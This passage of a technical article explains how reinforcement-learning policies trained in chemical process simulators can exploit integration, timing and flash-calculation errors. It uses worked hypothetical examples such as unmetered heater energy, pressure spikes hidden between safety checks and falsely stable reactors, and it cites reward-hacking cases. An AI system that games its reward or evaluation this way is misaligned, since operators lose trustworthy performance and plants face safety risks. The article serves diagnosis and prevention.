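# How trained control policies exploit numerical and thermodynamic errors in process simulators

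## How a policy learns from a simulated plant, and why it finds the simulator's errors

A control policy for a chemical plant is a rule that turns measurements, such as temperatures and flows, into control actions, such as opening a steam valve. Engineers have traditionally written these rules by hand or computed them from a model of the plant. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, produces the rule by trial and error. A training program lets the policy act, scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and adjusts the policy so that high-scoring actions become more likely. Trial and error on a working plant would be slow and dangerous, so the trials usually run in a process simulator, a program that computes how the plant would respond.

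Every simulator makes errors, but most are tolerable when an engineer uses sensible settings and checks the results. Training can turn these errors into a problem because it searches for the highest score, even if that score comes from an error. The resulting policy may depend on the error and fail on the plant. Researchers have documented such policies in some domains, especially robot simulation. For process simulators, the argument relies mostly on known error mechanisms and constructed examples of how a policy could exploit them.

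### The training loop

A small plant that separates methanol from water can serve as an example. The feed enters a vessel, where a steam coil heats it and boils off part of it, and then flows into a distillation column. A reboiler heats the bottom of the column, and a condenser at the top turns vapour back into liquid, some of which returns to the column as reflux. Methanol boils at a lower temperature than water, so it leaves at the top. *Soft Sensors and Process Control using AI and Dynamic Simulation* (Kubosawa, Onishi and Tsuruoka, 2022) describes how operators run such a column. At constant pressure, a colder top means purer methanol and a hotter bottom means purer water, so operators infer the composition from the temperatures and adjust the reboiler heat and the reflux.

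A policy controls the simulated plant in a loop. At each step, for example every five minutes, it receives measurements of the vessel's level, pressure and temperature, the temperatures along the column, and the flows. It returns an action, here the settings for the two steam valves and the reflux. The simulator advances the plant by five minutes under those settings and returns new measurements. A reward function scores the outcome as one number, such as the value of the methanol produced minus the cost of the steam. The training program stores all this data and periodically uses it to update the policy.

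Training maximises the return, the sum of all future rewards, each multiplied by γ^t. Here t is the number of intervals until the reward arrives, and γ, the discount factor, is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99 and five-minute intervals, a reward eight hours away still counts for 38 per cent of its value. This suits slow plants, where a change in heating may take hours to affect the product. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) sets up the same problem with the sign reversed, so that policies minimise a sum of costs, such as energy use and distance from a target temperature.

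Policies are trained in simulators because an untrained policy acts more or less at random, and Kubosawa and colleagues point out that such actions may drive a plant into unexpected states. Training on a real plant would also be slow, since a million five-minute intervals amount to nine and a half years of operation. Even a simulator can be too slow. *Optimizing Operation Recipes with Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Interpretable Control* (2025) notes that detailed dynamic models are often so complex that generating large amounts of training data with them becomes infeasible. Whoever sets up the training therefore has a reason to choose a simpler model or coarser numerical settings.

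Training in simulation can work well. Kubosawa and colleagues tested their method on a real methanol column that Mitsui Chemicals uses to train operators. Their agent estimated the methanol content of the feed by adjusting uncertain inputs of a simulator running alongside the column, so that the simulated temperatures and flows followed the real ones. It did not control the column itself. An agent trained only on simulated data had a mean squared error of 3.98 against samples from the plant, and one also trained on plant records had an error of 2.28. A model fitted to the same simulated data by ordinary supervised learning, without a simulator in the loop, had an error of 299. The comparison covers only one day of plant operation, but it shows that some of what a program learns in a simulator can be useful outside it.

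### What the simulator computes at each step

A dynamic process simulator stores the state of the plant as the moles of methanol and water and the amount of energy in each piece of equipment. It then calculates how these amounts change over a short time step. It usually takes many such steps to cover the five minutes between two actions.

The core of the calculation is bookkeeping. Hietala and Mäenpää (2025), in *Sim Dynamic Simulations*, the manual for the dynamic part of the process simulator HSC Sim, give three balances for a tank. Written in words, they are:

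- rate of change of total mass = mass flow in − mass flow out
- rate of change of each component = flow in − flow out + amount generated by reaction
- rate of change of enthalpy = volume × rate of change of pressure + enthalpy flowing in − enthalpy flowing out + heat supplied

Engineers measure the energy content of flowing material as enthalpy. The heated vessel has no reaction, so its component balances contain only flows. The heat term comes from the steam coil.

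The flows in the balances depend on pressures. Liquid flows from the vessel to the column through a valve, at a rate set by the valve's opening and the pressure difference across it. If the policy opens the steam valve, more liquid boils, which raises the pressure in the vessel and increases the flow to the column.

The simulator uses a flash calculation to find the temperature, pressure and proportion of vapour to liquid from the new amounts of methanol, water and energy in the vessel. The calculation searches for the one condition at which those amounts fit into the vessel's volume with vapour and liquid in equilibrium. No closed formula gives the answer for a realistic mixture, so the program starts with a guess and corrects it until the remaining discrepancy falls below a set tolerance.

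The property package, the set of formulas and fitted constants for the chemicals involved, then provides densities, enthalpies and other properties for each phase. According to the documentation of DWSIM, an open-source process simulator, the program first runs a flash calculation on a stream to find how the components divide between the phases, then computes the properties of each phase and combines them into properties of the mixture. The flash calculation also uses the property package, since equilibrium depends on how readily each component evaporates. *Differential-Algebraic Approach to Dynamic Simulations of Flash Drums* models a vessel of this kind in full, with an equation of state (a formula linking pressure, volume and temperature) for each phase. The model combines differential equations for the balances with algebraic equations that must hold at every instant.

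A column repeats much of this on every stage, with vapour rising from the stage below and liquid descending from the stage above. Bloor and colleagues mention that a single distillation column may have hundreds of state variables. Over a long training run, the simulator performs a very large number of integration steps, flash calculations and property evaluations, many of them at conditions no engineer has examined, because a partly trained policy chose the valve settings.

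### Mismatch, artifact, exploit

Model mismatch is any difference between the simulated plant and the real one. In *Robot Learning from Randomized Simulations*, Muratore, Ramos and colleagues (2021) attribute the gap between simulation and reality to omitted physical phenomena, wrong parameter values, and the division of continuous time into steps. Bloor and colleagues similarly distinguish uncertainty about the parameters of known equations from structural uncertainty, where the equations themselves may be wrong.

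A simulator artifact is, more narrowly, simulated behaviour that comes from the numerical method, or from a property formula used outside its fitted range, rather than from the plant. For example, a vessel's simulated temperature may jump up and down because the time step is too long. The equations may be correct, and a shorter step removes the jumps. If instead the simulated column loses less heat to the air than the real one because someone entered the wrong heat-transfer coefficient, that is mismatch, and solving the equations more accurately would not help.

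Property extrapolation is a borderline case between ordinary mismatch and an artifact. A vapour-pressure formula fitted to measurements between 20 and 120 °C still returns a number at 200 °C, but no measurement supports it. In one respect this is ordinary mismatch, since the equation is wrong at that temperature and a smaller time step will not correct it. The definition of an artifact includes extrapolation because the formula is sound inside its range and the error appears only when the simulation leaves that range.

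An exploit is a behaviour whose reward depends on a simulator artifact and disappears when the artifact is removed. Poor performance on the real plant is therefore not enough to establish an exploit. *Self-Optimizing Control of Continuous Processes Based on Reinforcement Learning* (2026), which trains a policy on a model of a stirred-tank reactor, warns that discrepancies between model and process may make the policy suboptimal in practice, and proposes further training on plant data. Such a policy is badly tuned for the real reactor, but its reward need not depend on any numerical fault. A policy that passes through a region full of artifacts but gains no reward from them is not exploiting them either.

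It is often impossible to tell from plant data alone which error is present. In the column studied by Kubosawa and colleagues, a faulty steam flowmeter changes the apparent heat input, and a wrong coefficient for heat loss to the air changes the heat output. Adjusting for either one can make the simulated heat balance match the plant's, and the measurements give no basis for choosing between them. A simulator can therefore match the plant's temperatures because one error offsets another, then become inaccurate when a policy operates the column differently.

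### Why the best simulated score tends to be too good

Write R(π) for the return that a policy π would earn on the real plant and S(π) for its return in the simulator. The difference between them is the simulator's error for that policy, e(π):

S(π) = R(π) + e(π)

Training selects a policy w with the highest S. Let b be the policy with the highest R, the one the engineers would choose if they could see real returns. Because w won, S(w) is at least as large as S(b), and rearranging gives

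e(w) − e(b) ≥ R(b) − R(w) ≥ 0

The winner's error is therefore at least as favourable as that of the truly best policy, and the two errors differ by at least the real return lost by choosing w. This holds without any assumption about probability. But e(w) need not be positive, because if the simulator underestimates every policy's return, the winner may be one whose return it underestimates less.

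How much the simulator is likely to overrate the best-scoring policy depends on how many policies are compared and how widely their errors vary. Suppose that 1,000 policies would all earn the same on the plant, and that the simulator adds to each an independent, normally distributed error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A policy picked at random has an expected error of 0, but the policy with the highest simulated return has an expected error of about 3.2, and its whole lead over the others is error. Searching more policies makes the highest score less trustworthy, though only slowly in this example, where the expected error rises from about 1.5 with 10 policies to 2.5 with 100 and 4.9 with a million.

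Real policies also differ in quality, so choosing the one that scores best in the simulator can still improve the plant, though by less than the simulator predicts. If real returns vary independently of the errors and by the same amount, the winner among 1,000 policies leads the average by about 4.6 in the simulator and by half that, 2.3, in the plant.

Roboticists have given the effect a name and a measure. Muratore, Treede and colleagues (2018), in *Domain Randomization for Simulation-Based Policy Optimization with Transferability Assessment*, call it the simulation optimisation bias. They consider a whole family of simulators that differ in their parameters, such as masses and friction coefficients. Training draws n simulators from the family and picks the policy with the best average return on those n. The bias is the expected value of this best average, minus the highest expected return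 that any single policy achieves over the whole family:

bias = E[max over π of the average return on n simulators] − max over π of E[return of π]

The bias can never be negative. The best average any policy achieves on the drawn simulators is at least as high as the average of any fixed policy. This inequality still holds after taking expectations, including when the fixed policy is the one that is best over the whole family. The bias also shrinks, in expectation, as the number of drawn simulators n grows, because a policy that has to do well in many simulators is less able to fit the peculiarities of one. This is one argument for domain randomisation, which varies the simulator's parameters during training. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019) tested the idea on physical machines in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*. Policies trained in a single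 simulator failed on the hardware, while policies trained with their method, which keeps adding simulators until an estimate of the bias is low enough, transferred directly.

The guarantee holds only if the real system lies within the family. This condition matters a great deal for plants, because changing the feed composition or outside temperature between episodes does not change the time step, flash routine or property formulas. An artifact common to all the simulators survives the averaging, even though the measured bias can fall towards zero. Roboticists have met the same limit with an ordinary modelling error. *What Transfers in Robot Learning?* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for which randomising the dynamics was not enough until the researchers improved the model of the motors, after which they randomised only the remaining uncertainty.

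### Training steers towards the error

Picking the best of 1,000 random candidates is a mild version of what training does. In that example, each policy's error is a fixed random draw. During training, a policy influences its error because its actions determine which states the plant visits, and the simulator is more wrong in some states than in others.

Yu, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *MOPO*, a method for learning policies from recorded data, state an exact formula for this dependence. If simulator and plant use the same reward function and differ only in how they move from one state to the next, then

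S(π) − R(π) = γ × (discounted sum of G over the states and actions that π visits in the simulator)

The sum is an expected value where chance is involved. If neither the plant nor the simulator is random, a given state and action lead to one next state in the simulator and another in the real plant. G is then the return the policy would earn on the real plant from the simulated next state, minus the return it would earn there from the true next state. A positive G means that the simulator moved to a better state than the real plant would have.

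This has two consequences for the vessel and column. First, the effect of an error depends on where it occurs. Yu and colleagues show that if the future return changes by at most L per unit of distance between states, then G is at most L times the distance between the simulated and the true next state. A temperature error of a tenth of a degree hardly matters where the return is flat, but may matter very much near a purity limit that determines whether the methanol can be sold. Second, a simulator that matches years of plant records can still be badly wrong along the path of a new policy if that path leaves the region the records cover, because the sum runs over the states that the policy visits in the simulator. Yu and colleagues studied models learned from data, and warn that optimisers may exploit the regions where such models are inaccurate. Their formula applies equally to a simulator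 that engineers have built from physical equations.

Suppose a simulated vessel gains energy from nowhere whenever its pressure falls below a certain value, and the steam this saves is worth 5 units of reward per interval. A random policy that reaches this low pressure in one interval out of 1,000 gains an average of 0.005 units per interval, which would be hard to detect among the normal fluctuations in reward. But those rare intervals score well, so training makes the actions that led to them more probable. The updated policy reaches the low pressure more often, and the advantage becomes easier to detect with each update. A policy that holds the vessel there collects all 5 units in every interval, a thousand times the original gain. Even a simulator that is accurate in 999 states out of 1,000 can be exploited this way if the policy can reach the remaining state and the error there raises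 the reward.

This is also why a simulator's average accuracy is only limited reassurance. Muratore and colleagues cite a 2010 hypothesis by Koos and colleagues that the fittest solutions in simulation often rely on poorly simulated phenomena.

In one case, the simulator was itself a neural network. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of accounts of unexpected results in machine learning, retells an experiment that David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber published in 2018. They trained a network to imitate a scenario from the video game Doom, in which monsters throw fireballs at the player, and then trained a small controller entirely inside the imitation. In early runs, the controller found movements that sometimes kept the monsters from firing and put out fireballs that had begun to form, which is impossible in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber explained that a policy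 of this kind usually fails in the actual environment "because it visits states where the model is wrong". Their controller could also read the simulator's internal state, an advantage that a plant policy would normally lack. The policy in the vessel example can exploit its simulator without that access, using only a pressure reading and a valve.

### Exploits and misspecified rewards

Unwanted behaviour can also come from the reward function. Suppose the reward function for the column gives points for every litre that leaves the top and has no term for purity. A policy that boils water over with the methanol will score well in the simulator and equally well on the real plant, because the water really does come over. The simulator is correct in this case, and the fault is in the reward function the engineers chose.

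The best-known example is a boat-racing game, CoastRunners, which Dharna and colleagues also describe. The trained agent circled in a lagoon, repeatedly hitting the same three targets as they reappeared, without finishing the race. It kept within the rules of the game, and its average score was 20 per cent above that of human players.

Comparing the return before and after transfer helps to distinguish a misspecified reward from a simulator exploit. If the reward is misspecified, the return stays high on the plant, but the engineers dislike the policy's behavior. If the policy exploits the simulator, the return falls on the plant because the low steam bill or high product flow behind it existed only in the simulation. Other causes, such as ordinary mismatch, can also lower the return, so a firmer test is to remove the suspected artifact and run the simulation again. Engineers need to write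 a new reward function to fix a misspecified reward, but change the simulator to fix an exploit. In the equation above, a misspecified reward is an error in R, while an exploit works through e.

Dharna and colleagues use "reward hacking" for both and call the boundary between them fuzzy. One case in process simulation falls on that boundary. Training programs commonly end an episode when the flash calculation fails. If the reward for each interval is negative, for example because it counts only steam costs and deviations from a target, a policy that provokes the failure avoids all the negative rewards that would have followed. The failure is an artifact, and the advantage disappears once the calculation converges, so the behaviour meets the definition of an exploit. But a large penalty for ending early would also remove the advantage, without any change to the flash calculation.

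## Time steps and calculation order in dynamic plant simulators

Dynamic simulators often use time steps of about half a second and treat some quantities as constant during each step. The resulting error depends on the formula used for each step, and on how often and in what order the simulator updates pressures, energies and compositions. Either can let a policy earn reward in the simulator that it would not earn in the real plant, as with the free energy in the low-pressure vessel.

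### How a simulator advances the plant

The simplest formula, explicit Euler, takes the rate of change at the start of a step, multiplies it by the length of the step and adds the result to the old value. If a tank is filling at 2 kg per second, a half-second step adds 1 kg, even if the inflow drops during that half second. HSC Sim uses this method for its tanks. Hietala and Mäenpää describe it as fast and accurate enough for most industrial applications, though they were judging it for ordinary simulation rather than for training policies.

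Aspen HYSYS Dynamics, the dynamic part of a widely used commercial simulator from AspenTech, instead uses implicit Euler integration, according to its manual. This method uses the rate of change at the end of each step. That rate depends on the still unknown new state, so the program has to solve an equation to find that state. Each step takes more computation, but steps can be much longer in a stiff plant, one where some changes are far faster than others.

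The pressure in a small vapour space is a typical fast-changing variable. If a pressure imbalance there decays at a rate of 10 per second, less than 1 per cent of it remains after half a second. With a half-second step, explicit Euler subtracts five times the imbalance, leaving one four times as large with the opposite sign. After the next step it is 16 times as large, and the simulation soon fails. Implicit Euler divides the imbalance by six at every step. It overestimates what remains after half a second, but the imbalance still disappears within a few steps and has little effect on the slower parts of the plant. Explicit Euler would need steps shorter than 0.2 seconds to stay stable here, and the simulator would have to use them for the whole plant.

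HYSYS also saves time by running its calculations at three frequencies. By default, it solves for pressures and flows at every half-second step, for energy every two steps and for composition every ten. Pressures change quickly and take relatively little computation. Compositions usually change slowly, and updating them involves flash calculations, which take a lot of computation. Between updates, the program uses the old values.

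The effect of using a composition that is five seconds old depends on how quickly the equipment replaces its contents. In five seconds, a well-mixed vessel that takes ten minutes to replace its contents moves less than 1 per cent of the way towards a new feed composition, so the old value is harmless. A column stage that holds only ten seconds' worth of liquid moves 39 per cent of the way in the same time, so the old value is badly out of date.

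Calculation order adds another small error. SysCAD, a simulator for mineral and chemical plants, passes on a unit's internal outputs as soon as it has evaluated that unit, according to its *Solver Methodology*. Later units in the sequence can then use newer values than earlier units. In a recycle loop, the first unit evaluated has to use a value from the previous step.

Suppose a simulator with a half-second time step removes material from one tank at the current flow but adds it to the next tank at the previous step's flow. When the flow falls from 10 to 8 kg per second, the second tank receives 1 kg that never left the first. When the flow returns to 10, 1 kg disappears. Over any run, the total error is the step length times the difference between the first and last flows, so a policy cannot accumulate it by moving the valve back and forth. This error is a poor target for training because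 a policy can benefit from it only once.

Users can change most of these settings. SysCAD offers fixed or variable steps and a choice between Euler and Runge-Kutta methods. Runge-Kutta methods evaluate the rates of change several times per step to follow curves more closely. AspenTech's *Nothing Stays the Same for Long* (2019) recommends smaller steps for compressors and larger ones for distillation columns. If a plant has both, the user has to compromise, and the need for fast training favours the larger step.

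Default integrator settings don't guarantee an accurate simulation either. In the chemical engineering forum post *Dynamic Simulation Hysys*, marchese85 (2010) described a batch distillation simulation that was highly unstable and violated its material and energy balances at the default settings. The post gives no details of the model, so the settings may not have been the cause. An engineer who noticed these errors would discard the run, but a training program keeps the data as long as the simulator returns numbers.

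### A constructed example: an unstable reactor that looks stable

Simulators use implicit Euler because it suppresses fast changes that would have died away anyway, but it can also suppress oscillations that would have grown. The example below is made up for illustration and does not come from a recorded training run.

In a stirred reactor whose reaction releases heat, the temperature can oscillate at some operating conditions. A small rise in temperature speeds up the reaction, which releases more heat until the reactant runs low and the temperature falls again. The operating condition is unstable if each swing is larger than the last. Near such a condition, the size of the oscillation is proportional to e^(st), where s is the growth rate and t is time, and its phase advances by w radians per second. The oscillation dies away if s is negative.

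Implicit Euler with step h divides the amplitude at every step by

√((1 − hs)² + (hw)²)

If this number is above 1, the simulated oscillation shrinks. Squaring it and cancelling the 1 gives the condition

h(s² + w²) > 2s

For s = 0.05 and w = 0.5 per second, the oscillation has a period of 12.6 seconds and grows twentyfold in a minute. With h = 0.5, the left side is 0.126 and the right side is 0.1, so the simulated oscillation decays instead of growing. The error is hard to see because each cycle spans about 25 steps, which looks like adequate resolution, and the simulated frequency is within half a per cent of the true one.

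| Step (seconds) | Simulated growth rate (per second) | Amplitude after one minute, starting from 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.013 | 0.46 |
| 0.25 | 0.019 | 3.0 |
| 0.1 | 0.038 | 9.5 |
| 0.01 | 0.049 | 18.6 |
| Exact solution | 0.050 | 20.1 |

Suppose this condition is also the most profitable one, because the higher temperature converts more of the feed. A policy that sets the cooling valve every five minutes would learn to run the reactor there, since in the simulator the reactor settles and earns well. On the plant, a disturbance of a thousandth of a degree would grow to a full degree in 138 seconds. The oscillation would go through about 24 cycles before the policy acted again, and by then the reactor would probably have tripped its safety system or entered a large, sustained oscillation. The behaviour is an exploit because a shorter time step removes both the false damping and the reward.

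Anyone who checks a policy by repeating its run with a smaller step could miss the oscillation if the run is too short. The table shows that the oscillation still grows with a step of 0.25 seconds, but so slowly that the same disturbance takes more than six minutes to reach one degree.

The danger is greatest for fast oscillations. When the period is ten minutes, a half-second step hides the instability only if the oscillation takes more than about ten hours to grow by a factor of e (2.7). Most large reactors would be safe from this error at the default step. If a user raises the step to five seconds to speed up training, the limit falls to about one hour, and the simulator hides instabilities that matter within a shift.

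A runaway without oscillation looks stable only at much longer steps. With w = 0, the condition becomes hs > 2, so for a temperature that grows at 0.05 per second, the steps would have to be longer than 40 seconds. At shorter steps, implicit Euler makes such a runaway look slightly faster than it is.

Explicit Euler has the opposite bias and can make a decaying oscillation grow. With s = −0.05 and the same w and h, the simulated oscillation grows at 0.013 per second, the mirror image of the first line of the table. This error is usually less dangerous for a plant policy, because training would steer the policy away from a condition that is in fact safe, and the plant would lose some profit. The error is harmful where a policy can use the extra energy, as when simulated swimmers propelled themselves with Euler errors.

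### A constructed example: heat that the meter misses

The second example depends on calculations that run at different frequencies. It is also hypothetical, and it assumes something about the program that may not hold for HYSYS or any other particular simulator.

Suppose a simulator takes half-second steps and runs its energy balance on every second step. The balance samples the heater duty only when it runs, and applies that value to the whole second since the last balance. The reward function penalizes heat use at every step. A policy can switch a 1 MW heater on or off at each step.

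If the heater is on only during the steps when the energy balance runs, the meter records 1 MW for half a second, or 0.5 MJ. The balance adds 1 MW to the vessel for a full second, or 1 MJ, so half of the heat is unmetered. With the opposite timing, the meter records 0.5 MJ and the vessel receives no heat.

A policy that switched the heater at random would gain nothing on average, because half of its "on" steps would coincide with an energy balance and half would not. An engineer who tested the simulator with random inputs would therefore find that the heat delivered matched the heat metered over a long run. Training can still find the error, because sequences with favourable timing score better. The policy can also work out the timing from its measurements. If the temperature changes only when the energy balance runs, a change in the latest reading means that the balance will not run on the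 next step but will run on the one after.

The policy can exploit this error every second, unlike the recycle error. Over an hour, the simulated heater would consume 1,800 MJ and deliver 3,600 MJ. On a real vessel, the heater would deliver only 1,800 MJ, half of what is needed, and the policy would also wear out the switchgear.

Holding each action for a whole number of energy intervals makes the energy balance agree with the meter. An interval here lasts two steps, so an action held for n intervals covers 2n steps, and exactly n of them include an energy balance. The balance therefore credits n MJ for each megawatt, and the meter records the same amount. The totals match even if the action starts halfway through an interval, although the heat then arrives up to one interval early or late.

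An action that lasts 2.5 seconds breaks the rule. Its five steps contain either two or three energy balances, depending on where it starts. A policy that alternates between five steps on and five steps off can start every heating period where it gets three balances, so it receives 3 MJ for every 2.5 MJ counted as its use. The gain shrinks as actions become longer, because each period of heating can yield at most 0.5 MJ of uncounted energy. With five-minute actions, the gain would be less than 0.2 per cent even if the action were one step off a whole number of intervals.

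Holding each action for longer does not reliably prevent this exploit if the simulator contains faster controllers of its own. A policy may set a target temperature every five minutes and leave an on-off thermostat to switch the heater every few steps. The policy may then find a target at which the thermostat's timing lets it exploit the error. A more thorough remedy is to change the energy balance so that it adds up the duty from every step since it last ran, because the metered heat then matches the heat delivered under any switching pattern.

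Some simulators have tools for finding or correcting such gaps. HYSYS has an integrator option for closing component material and energy balances, and SysCAD includes a mass and energy audit. Whether these help depends on which numbers they compare. An audit that takes the heater duty when the energy balance is calculated and multiplies it by one second will match the balance exactly and miss the free heat. To find it, the audit has to add up the duty independently at every step, as the meter does.

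### Adaptive steps, tolerances and events

Many solvers adjust the length of each step automatically. The Dormand-Prince method, used by MATLAB's ode45, calculates two estimates of the new state from the same set of rates, one more accurate than the other, and uses the difference between them to estimate the error. If the estimated error exceeds the tolerance, the solver discards the step and tries a shorter one. If it is well below the tolerance, the solver lengthens the next step.

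The Eclipse Foundation's *ODE solver integrator options*, documentation for an open-source simulator, distinguishes an absolute tolerance, which limits the size of the error, from a relative tolerance, which limits the error as a fraction of the value and so permits larger errors in larger values. With a relative tolerance of one in 10,000, a column stage that holds 100 moles may be wrong by 0.01 mole after a step, and a product tank that holds 100,000 moles may be wrong by 10. The reward usually depends on the amount of product, so the same setting permits the largest errors where they affect the reward most.

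The tolerance also applies to one step at a time. Suppose every step wrongly adds 0.01 mole of methanol to the product tank, which is within the tolerance. At one step per second, the tank gains 864 moles in a day, or nearly 28 kg. If the errors had random signs, they would mostly cancel and leave a typical total of about 3 moles. Training pushes the plant towards states where the errors add up in the policy's favour.

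Simulation errors in a temperature that a controller holds near its target tend to fade, but errors in stored amounts and running totals of product or steam persist because nothing returns those quantities to their correct values. Rewards are mostly calculated from such totals.

Tighter tolerances take more computing time, as the Eclipse Foundation notes, but how much more depends on the method. With Dormand-Prince, the error of a step shrinks with the fifth power of the step's length, so a tolerance ten times stricter requires only about 1.6 times as many steps. With Euler's method, making the accumulated result ten times more accurate takes about ten times as many steps. Loosening the tolerance of a high-order solver to speed up training therefore saves relatively little time for the accuracy lost.

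Adaptive solvers also assume that rates of change vary smoothly within a step. This assumption fails whenever a valve closes, a safety system trips or a liquid starts to boil. Solvers detect such events by tracking a quantity that changes sign when they occur, such as the pressure minus its limit. If the quantity is negative at the start of a step and positive at the end, the solver searches for the moment of crossing and restarts the integration there. If the pressure crosses the limit and comes back within the same step, the quantity is negative at both ends and the solver misses the event.

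A policy could exploit the time between a simulator's checks when briefly exceeding a limit increases its reward. Suppose a shutdown rule ends an episode at 3,000 kPa and the simulator checks the pressure every four seconds. A policy that produces two-second peaks above the limit, timed to fall between checks, gets the extra production without triggering the shutdown. The real safety system would trip on the first peak. Limiting the step length makes such peaks harder to hide, and restarting the solver at every new action prevents a long step from skipping a short action.

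Phase boundaries cause a similar problem inside the equations. For example, a 1 MW heater might be warming 100 kg of water that is 0.1 °C below its boiling point. If the simulator fixes the phase as liquid at the start of a one-second step, all the heat goes into raising the temperature, and the water ends the step about 2.3 °C above boiling. In reality, nearly all of that heat would turn about 0.4 kg of water into steam. If the next step converts the excess energy into vapour, the error is only a short delay. If the program instead resets the temperature to the boiling point and discards the excess, almost 1 MJ disappears. In a reactor that needs cooling, this would remove heat without using the cooling system, and a policy could exploit it repeatedly by moving the liquid back and forth across the boundary.

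An adaptive solver would usually detect the kink and shorten its steps, but a plant that hovers at a phase boundary can force it to take so many tiny steps that the run barely advances. The Eclipse Foundation's simulator, for example, allows steps as short as 10⁻¹⁵ of a time unit by default. Users who raise the minimum step to avoid such slow runs have to decide what the solver should do when it reaches the minimum without meeting the tolerance. If it continues anyway, the stated tolerance no longer holds at the states where the equations are hardest to solve.

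### The Tennessee Eastman benchmark

Results from the Tennessee Eastman process, a well-known plant model, depended strongly on the solver, although the integration itself was sound. James Downs and Ernest Vogel published the model in 1993 as a test problem for control engineers, based on a real process. It has a reactor, a condenser, a separator, a compressor and a stripper, and researchers still use it to compare methods of control and fault diagnosis. In *Revision of the Tennessee Eastman Process Model* (2015), Bathelt, Ricker and Jelali investigated why its results varied with the solver.

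Three runs of the model, each with a different solver, simulated a little over an hour of operation without a controller. The solvers were Euler, the third-order Bogacki-Shampine method, and Dormand-Prince, each with a step or maximum step of one second. Random disturbances affected the temperature of the reactor's cooling water and the composition of one feed, and a steady change in the cooling valve kept the reactor below its shutdown pressure of 3,000 kPa for as long as possible. The reactor's temperature and pressure followed clearly different paths in the three runs.

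The three solvers gave different results because of the program's random-number generator. The program used the same generator for measurement noise and disturbances, and it drew new values for the noise every time it evaluated the plant. Downs and Vogel had expected one evaluation per step, but MATLAB's simulation environment evaluates the plant separately for its outputs and its rates of change, and solvers with several stages evaluate it more often still. Each solver had therefore drawn a different number of values by the time the program needed new ones for a disturbance, so each simulated plant received different disturbances. Integration error was also a plausible cause, since one second is about the longest step at which Euler remains stable on this model, but the solvers agreed when Bathelt and colleagues switched off the disturbances.

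Bathelt and colleagues conclude that earlier results from the model remain correct, because its physics and chemistry were unaffected. Each run was a valid simulation of some sequence of disturbances, but repeating it with another solver or time step produced a different sequence.

Their revision gives the disturbances their own random-number sequence and updates them in chronological order. Previously, when two disturbances were due for an update within the same step, the order could depend on the solver. With both corrections, the three solvers produced the same curves. The revised program also calculates only the outputs or only the rates of change when it doesn't need both, which cut the running time by at least 40 per cent in every comparison.

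The timings give an estimate of how much simulation time training on such a model would take. With Euler at one-second steps, the revised model simulated 15 hours of operation in 1.84 seconds on a desktop computer. At that speed, a million five-minute intervals would take about 2.8 hours, not counting the policy's own calculations. Dormand-Prince with the same maximum step would take nearly 18 hours. Euler is the simplest method, but it was not the fastest. Bogacki-Shampine can take four-second steps on this model, and it simulated the same 15 hours in 1.29 seconds.

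Bathelt and colleagues did not study trained policies, but the original program also allowed a policy's actions to change later disturbances. With an adaptive solver, the number of evaluations depends on how the plant moves, and therefore on the actions. Different actions use up different quantities of random numbers, which leads to different disturbances later. If every training episode started from the same random seed, a policy could in principle learn actions whose main effect was to bring about a favourable disturbance, such as cooler water, which no real valve can do. Using a new seed for every episode would make this impossible to learn, and the revised model removes the link between actions and disturbances.

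An engineer who suspects that a policy depends on integration error can replay its recorded actions through the original model with a more accurate solver. If the return falls, the policy may have been exploiting the old solver, or the new solver may have produced less favourable disturbances. To tell which, the engineer would have to repeat the replay without disturbances, or over many seeds with each solver.

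The revised model makes this comparison cleaner only with the right settings. Its disturbance corrections are optional and switched on with a numerical flag, so two groups using the revised model can still get different behaviour. Because the published comparison ran without a controller, measurement noise could not affect the plant. A policy acts on noisy measurements and could carry any remaining difference in the noise back into the process. The same flag can switch the noise off, which leaves the integration method as the only difference between two runs of the policy.

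## Flash calculations that fail during training

When a flash calculation fails during training, the program may reuse an old answer, assume that only one phase exists, accept an unfinished result or stop the run. Each response can raise a policy's reward under some conditions, as the constructed examples below show. Researchers do not appear to have published a case in which a trained policy exploited a failed flash.

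### How a flash calculation works

The simplest flash calculation takes the temperature and pressure as given. If the simulator has the energy content instead of the temperature, it can run this calculation inside a loop that adjusts the temperature until the energy matches. *Real-Gas Effects and Phase Separation in Underexpanded Jets at Engine-Relevant Conditions* (2018), a study of high-pressure jets, uses this scheme. Each trial temperature requires its own flash, so one update of one vessel can take several.

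Let zᵢ be the mole fraction of component i in the whole mixture, xᵢ its fraction in the liquid, yᵢ its fraction in the vapour, and V the share of all moles that is vapour. The K-value of a component is the ratio

Kᵢ = yᵢ / xᵢ

A component with a K-value above 1 is more concentrated in the vapour. Since the two phases together must contain exactly the original mixture, zᵢ = V yᵢ + (1 − V) xᵢ, which gives

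xᵢ = zᵢ / (1 + V(Kᵢ − 1)) and yᵢ = Kᵢ xᵢ

The fractions in each phase must add up to 1. Subtracting one sum from the other leaves a single equation for V, the Rachford-Rice equation:

Σ zᵢ(Kᵢ − 1) / (1 + V(Kᵢ − 1)) = 0

For a mixture of two components in equal amounts, with K-values of 2 and 0.5, the equation gives V = 0.5, so half of the mixture is vapour. The lighter component makes up two-thirds of the vapour and one-third of the liquid.

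The equation has a solution between 0 and 1 only if Σ Kᵢzᵢ and Σ zᵢ/Kᵢ are both greater than 1. If the first sum is too small, the K-values describe a mixture that is all liquid, and if the second is too small, one that is all vapour.

The K-values themselves usually depend on the compositions of the two phases, which the program does not know yet. It therefore works by successive substitution:

1. Guess the K-values, often with Wilson's formula, which needs only the temperature, the pressure and three constants for each component.
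2. Solve the Rachford-Rice equation for V.
3. Calculate the composition of each phase.
4. Use the property package to calculate new K-values for those compositions.
5. Stop if the K-values have changed by less than the tolerance. Otherwise return to step 2.

*PTFlash* (2022), a software framework for flash calculations, stops when no K-value changes by more than one part in 100 million. If it has not converged after nine iterations, it switches to directly minimising the Gibbs energy, which is lowest at equilibrium when temperature and pressure are fixed.

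This procedure assumes that two phases exist, but whether they do is often unknown beforehand. In *The isothermal flash problem. Part I. Stability* (1982), Michael Michelsen proposed a test to run first. The mixture is unstable and will split if forming a tiny amount of a new phase of some composition would lower the total Gibbs energy. On a graph of Gibbs energy against composition, this means that the tangent at the mixture's composition lies above the curve somewhere.

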